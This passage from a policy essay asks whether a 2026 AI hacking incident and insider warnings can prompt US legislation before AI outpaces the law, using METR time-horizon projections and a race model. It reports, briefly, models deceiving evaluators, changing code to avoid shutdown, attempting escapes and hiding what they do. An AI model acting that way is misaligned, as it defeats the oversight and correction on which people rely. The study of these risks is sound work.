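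There are two reasons for caution. Congress normally spends August away from Washington, so the incident came just before the break and the warnings just after it. A resignation in late July might have led to as little as the incident did. The people who heard the warnings had also already heard about Hugging Face. In a letter written in the week after the insiders spoke out, Hawley and Blumenthal used the hacking incidents to argue that AI agents could "wreak havoc". ARI's letter cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers.

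An earlier episode helps separate the effect of warnings from that of failures. In May 2023, when no comparable incident had occurred, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senators held hearings and private forums, and President Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers to share safety test results. Congress passed no law, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

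In 2023, warnings alone put AI on the agenda and led to executive action. In 2026, warnings and an incident led to more demanding bills and further executive action, this time voluntary. This partly supports the view that politicians can take AI seriously without a disaster. The Senate majority leader was negotiating a bill that included the power to block models, although AI had killed nobody in the events that prompted it. But neither year supports the stronger claim that politicians will pass a binding law without a disaster.

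The insiders' warnings also lacked some of what makes an event persuasive, because they were predictions that anyone could dismiss by questioning the insiders' motives, as Trump did. Nobody disputed that the Hugging Face attack had happened. The warnings and the attack each made up for a weakness in the other, which may be why advocates nearly always mentioned them together.

### What was present and what was missing

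Several conditions that had helped earlier laws pass were in place in the autumn of 2026. Advocates had bills ready, some of them a year old. The responsible company had admitted its part, so nobody could blame an unknown hacker. Further events also kept attention on the subject. By late September, Roll Call described news of AI models breaking into government databases as increasingly common.

The July incident mainly lacked a victim whom people could picture. Megan Garcia could tell legislators about her son, and the families of the Colgan passengers came to Washington for years. Hugging Face was a company most Americans had never heard of, and it recovered. Schatz told reporters that senators should return to Washington before the election only if there was a "catastrophic event" involving AI. Although he was one of the Senate's strongest supporters of regulation, he did not treat the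 July incident as such an event.

Even deaths might not have been enough to get a law passed, as Deepwater Horizon showed. In 2026, President Trump and Speaker Johnson both opposed legislation, and the speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on. The parties also disagreed about state laws, and an election was weeks away. A deadly accident would have made it politically riskier for Trump and Johnson to oppose legislation, but it would not have settled who should regulate AI.

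In the earlier cases, industry's position matched the outcome better than any other condition did, but in this case industry's position was divided. Several companies said publicly that they wanted rules, which the oil industry did not do after Deepwater Horizon. They also signed an accord that made rules seem less urgent, and Anthropic's draft shows that a company can support regulation in general while opposing its strictest versions.

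It is too early to count 2026 as a failure. By December 4, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress took more than 500 days to respond to each of the Exxon Valdez spill and the Colgan crash. Schatz and others hoped to act in the weeks between the election and the new year, but any bill that does not pass by January 3, 2027, will have to start again in the new Congress. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework for "constant oversight" of advanced AI that does not mention overriding state laws. Adam Thierer, a prominent critic of AI regulation, has said there will be no compromise unless she agrees to override them. Even if the two sides agree, their bill will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

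## Whether the window would come early enough

If Congress passes one of the stronger AI bills in 2027, most of its duties may not bind companies until 2028 or later. A similar delay mattered less for chemical plants, because their dangers changed little between 1986 and 1988. AI models improve so quickly that by the time a law takes effect, they may be far more capable than the ones that prompted it.

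A response is early enough if the event, the law and its entry into force all come before the point after which people can no longer correct the course of AI. In other words:

date of the event + time to law + time to effect < date of that point

Nobody knows when such a point would come, or whether there is one. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, offers one way to recognize it by sorting incidents in which people lose control of AI into five levels of severity. At level 3, people can still intervene and reverse the problem. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, perhaps because the system is hiding what it does or working against its safety mechanisms. The researchers expect people to lose control gradually, so officials could pass the point without noticing.

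A law can also come too early, before anyone knows what it should require. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats knowing about a risk and being able to control it as separate conditions for managing the risk. A policy window is most useful when people know enough to choose a remedy and can still apply it.

### How far AI could advance during the delay

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the specialists needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

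GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it works. Models usually finish much faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*: time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after enactment. If the trend continues, time horizons would double five times during that delay, increasing by a factor of 32.

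| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks to the aviation security law | 69 days | 1.5 times |
| Colgan crash to the airline safety law | 535 days | 30 times |
| Bhopal to the American right-to-know law | 683 days | 75 times |
| Signing of the SAFE AI Act to the start of most duties | 18 months | 32 times |
| A delay as long as Colgan's, then SAFE's 18 months | About 3 years | 940 times |

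In November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 32 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. But the formula soon gives implausible results over longer periods. Companies filed their first emissions reports 1,306 days after Bhopal. In that time, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a single task that would take an expert about fifty years, and few such tasks exist.

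The calculation shows how much can change during an ordinary legislative delay, but a model that can finish tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as likely to cause a disaster. The danger also depends on what developers have trained the model to do, which other systems it can reach and how closely people watch it.

The measure is also narrow. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each one is self-contained. METR (2026) cautions that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and that doubling a horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A horizon of several months would be hard to interpret, since people seldom work that long without talking to anyone else.

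*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from such benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

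Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time seems fairly solid for the tasks METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied several parts of the analysis, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But small changes compound over 18 months, so the factor would be 47 instead of 32 if the doubling time were 10 percent shorter, and 23 if it were 10 percent longer. At the 6 to 7 months that METR originally estimated for the long-run trend, the factor would be only 6 to 8.

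### Why a warning might come too late or mislead

Governments often learn from accidents, but the law professor Jonathan Wiener doubts that they can learn about the worst risks this way. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts these risks with the better-known "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each gain by taking more until they ruin it. Societies can solve commons problems because they see the damage, learn from experience and agree on rules. The "tragedy of the uncommons" concerns catastrophes so rare that people have no examples to remember, so they tend to neglect the risk. The threat of punishment may also fail to deter anyone, because such a catastrophe could destroy the courts that would impose it.

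Kuran and Sunstein blamed the same mental shortcut for exaggerated fears of chemicals. Wiener expects it to make the public worry too little about rare catastrophes, and less than experts do. The autumn of 2026 only partly fits his prediction. AI company insiders gave the most alarming warnings, but most Americans also told pollsters they were concerned, even if they ranked other issues higher.

Wiener argues that people have good reason to take precautions when they cannot learn from experience. He also warns that a badly chosen precaution could create a different catastrophe. His argument for precaution would be much weaker if people could learn about the larger danger from smaller AI failures.

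*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people would more likely draw the wrong lesson from smaller failures. An AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Suppose a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies could argue for building more powerful AI, either because society needs it to defend against pandemics or because a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick.

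Covid-19 is their main example of a wasted warning. For years, specialists had worried about leaks from laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Even the possibility that such a leak started the pandemic might have been enough to end the riskiest research. But in August 2025 that research was still continuing around the world with few restrictions, and the subject had become more politicized.

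Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor disaster could still lead to a ban on superintelligence. After the September 11 attacks, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq got their chance, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A ban on superintelligence would similarly need supporters in government before the disaster. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, so their view is closer to Chatham House's than their pessimism suggests.

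The response to the Hugging Face attack does not fit their prediction very well. The models involved were far from superintelligent, yet the bills that followed also cover more powerful future models. But the insiders' warnings probably did as much as the attack to draw attention to those future models.

### A race that a warning may not slow

Competitors might not slow down even if everyone understood a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

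In the model, *V* is the value of AGI, *I* is the cost of deploying it, and *π* is the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of *D*, no matter which of them deployed it. *S* is the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player wants to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out. Each player therefore races whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

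Suppose that *V* is 50, *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and *S* is zero, so the winner takes everything. If *D* is 100, leading is worth 10 and following is worth −20. Then an accident convinces both players that *D* is 500. Leading is now worth −70, but following is worth −100. Leading is still better by 30, so both players keep racing toward a result they expect to be bad. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as *D* increases.

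A warning could even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, each has another reason to build it first, which grows stronger as *D* rises. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has not to attack.

Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the two players are equally capable, care only about expected value and face the same loss, and that the winner takes nearly everything. The follower's payoff also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway. If both waited, neither would risk the loss, so the size of *D* would matter a great deal. Tan's model begins with the race already under way. On the earlier decision of whether to race at all, he cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that cooperation can be stable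 if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan also assumes that a warning would change only what the players believe about *D*. An accident might instead convince them that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which would lower *π*. In the example, if both players lowered *π* from 0.8 to 0.4, they would race only for a prize worth more than 25, up from 12.5. They would still race for a prize worth 50, but no longer for one worth 20.

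Tan concludes that a warning will slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit money before deploying AGI, and keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay this cost, so it would not cancel out. Governments could also require the winner to share the gains. If the follower received half of *V*, neither player would benefit from going first. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the suicide region completely. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help.

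### Why there might still be time

The pessimistic arguments are most convincing if AI jumps from causing minor harm to being impossible to stop. If it improves gradually, people should see many smaller failures first, and the IST researchers believe this is already happening. In experiments, models have deceived evaluators and changed code to avoid being shut down. Some released products have behaved similarly, and people often dismiss these incidents as glitches.

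Smaller failures are more useful if engineers can learn from them. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and redesign the craft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands AI models that well. They also fear that people will get used to the failures, and that a slightly more competent escape attempt will not be news if models have often tried to escape before.

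The time the smaller failures would give governments depends on how early they come and how fast AI is improving. Suppose, for illustration, that the first alarming failure happened when time horizons were one hundredth of the level at which people could lose control. Governments would have about two years to respond if time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and almost four if they doubled every seven months. A delay as long as Colgan's followed by SAFE's 18 months would take about three years. That would be a year too long at the faster rate but would leave a year to spare at the slower one.

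Progress could also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's own contribution to AI research probably caused most of the increase.

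Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the report convinced him AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He still considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power could slow research even when AI does all the work.

Officials can sometimes act quickly without a new law. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the robotaxi accident, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow about 15 percent in 22 days and 2 percent in three days. But both agencies used powers that legislators had given them long before, and no federal agency has comparable authority over AI models. Executive action also depends on who is in office. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before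 President Trump revoked it.

Those who expect leaders to act without a disaster point out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had used them. Agreeing on limits took much longer. In August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. It is encouraging that a binding agreement followed a near miss so quickly, but governments had been negotiating a test ban since the 1950s. Everyone also knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has no equivalent example of what the worst outcome would look like.

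### What preparation can shorten

Governments can shorten some of the delays that follow a disaster, for example by drafting bills in advance, as Chatham House recommends for treaties. This saves time only when the main obstacle is the lack of a draft, which was not the case with oil spills before 1989 or with AI in September 2026.

A ready draft can also forestall stronger regulation, as Hashim feared Anthropic's bill would. Anthropic promised to revise the leaked draft after AI safety advocates objected to it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In the first weeks after a disaster, critics might not have time to find the weaknesses in such a bill. Publishing drafts early would reduce this risk but would also give opponents more time to organize.

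Legislators can shorten the wait for a law to take effect more easily than the time it takes to pass one, because they choose when its provisions begin. A bill could let a regulator stop dangerous models as soon as it becomes law, and still give companies 18 months to meet detailed standards. The 2001 aviation security law had similarly staggered deadlines.

Emergency powers are of little use to a new agency with no staff who can judge which model is dangerous. Using them to switch off a model that hospitals and banks depend on could itself be a disaster, which is the kind of trade-off Wiener warns about. An official might also use the powers to punish a company for political reasons. Requiring a judge to review each order within a few days would limit such abuse without delaying the first response.

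Incident reporting would help officials learn about a failure sooner. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but the Hugging Face attack fell below the thresholds in California and New York. Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the 72 hours would begin only after the evaluators had finished their assessment. METR's time horizon tests, for example, usually take at least one to two weeks.

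With lower thresholds, officials would learn of more near misses, but trivial reports would also overwhelm them. Companies might test their models less thoroughly if they had to report what they found. Reports can also contain information that would help competitors. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Readers could see METR's main conclusions but not much of the evidence for them. Companies could instead report confidentially to a regulator. That might lead to a faster official response, but the public would not learn of the incident, so it could not become a focusing event.

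Governments could also agree in advance which events will trigger which responses. This would partly answer Gwern's objection that skeptics can always deny that a warning shot has occurred, because the agreement would already define what counts as one. The IST researchers designed their severity levels to help policymakers decide when to intervene. A trigger set at level 3 would require action while people could still reverse the problem.

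Triggers are hard to set at the right level. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so an unforeseen kind of danger might not count. Critics said these conditions would make a dangerous model harder to stop. But if the trigger were too easy to meet, false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

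Sunset clauses, which end a law on a certain date unless legislators renew it, could make an emergency law easier to pass by reassuring people who worry that a mistake made in alarm will become permanent. But temporary provisions sometimes become permanent anyway. Congress set expiration dates for 16 surveillance provisions after the September 11 attacks, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause can also end a useful law, since opponents only have to prevent a renewal vote, probably at a time when the public has lost interest. And if a law expired three years after it was signed but its main duties began after 18 months, those duties would apply for only 18 months.

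Time limits can apply to other parts of a bill too. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is short for a statute, but at METR's rate it is ten doublings, a factor of 1,024. Lawmakers could instead make a provision expire when models reach a certain level of capability, but they would need a reliable way to measure it, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.
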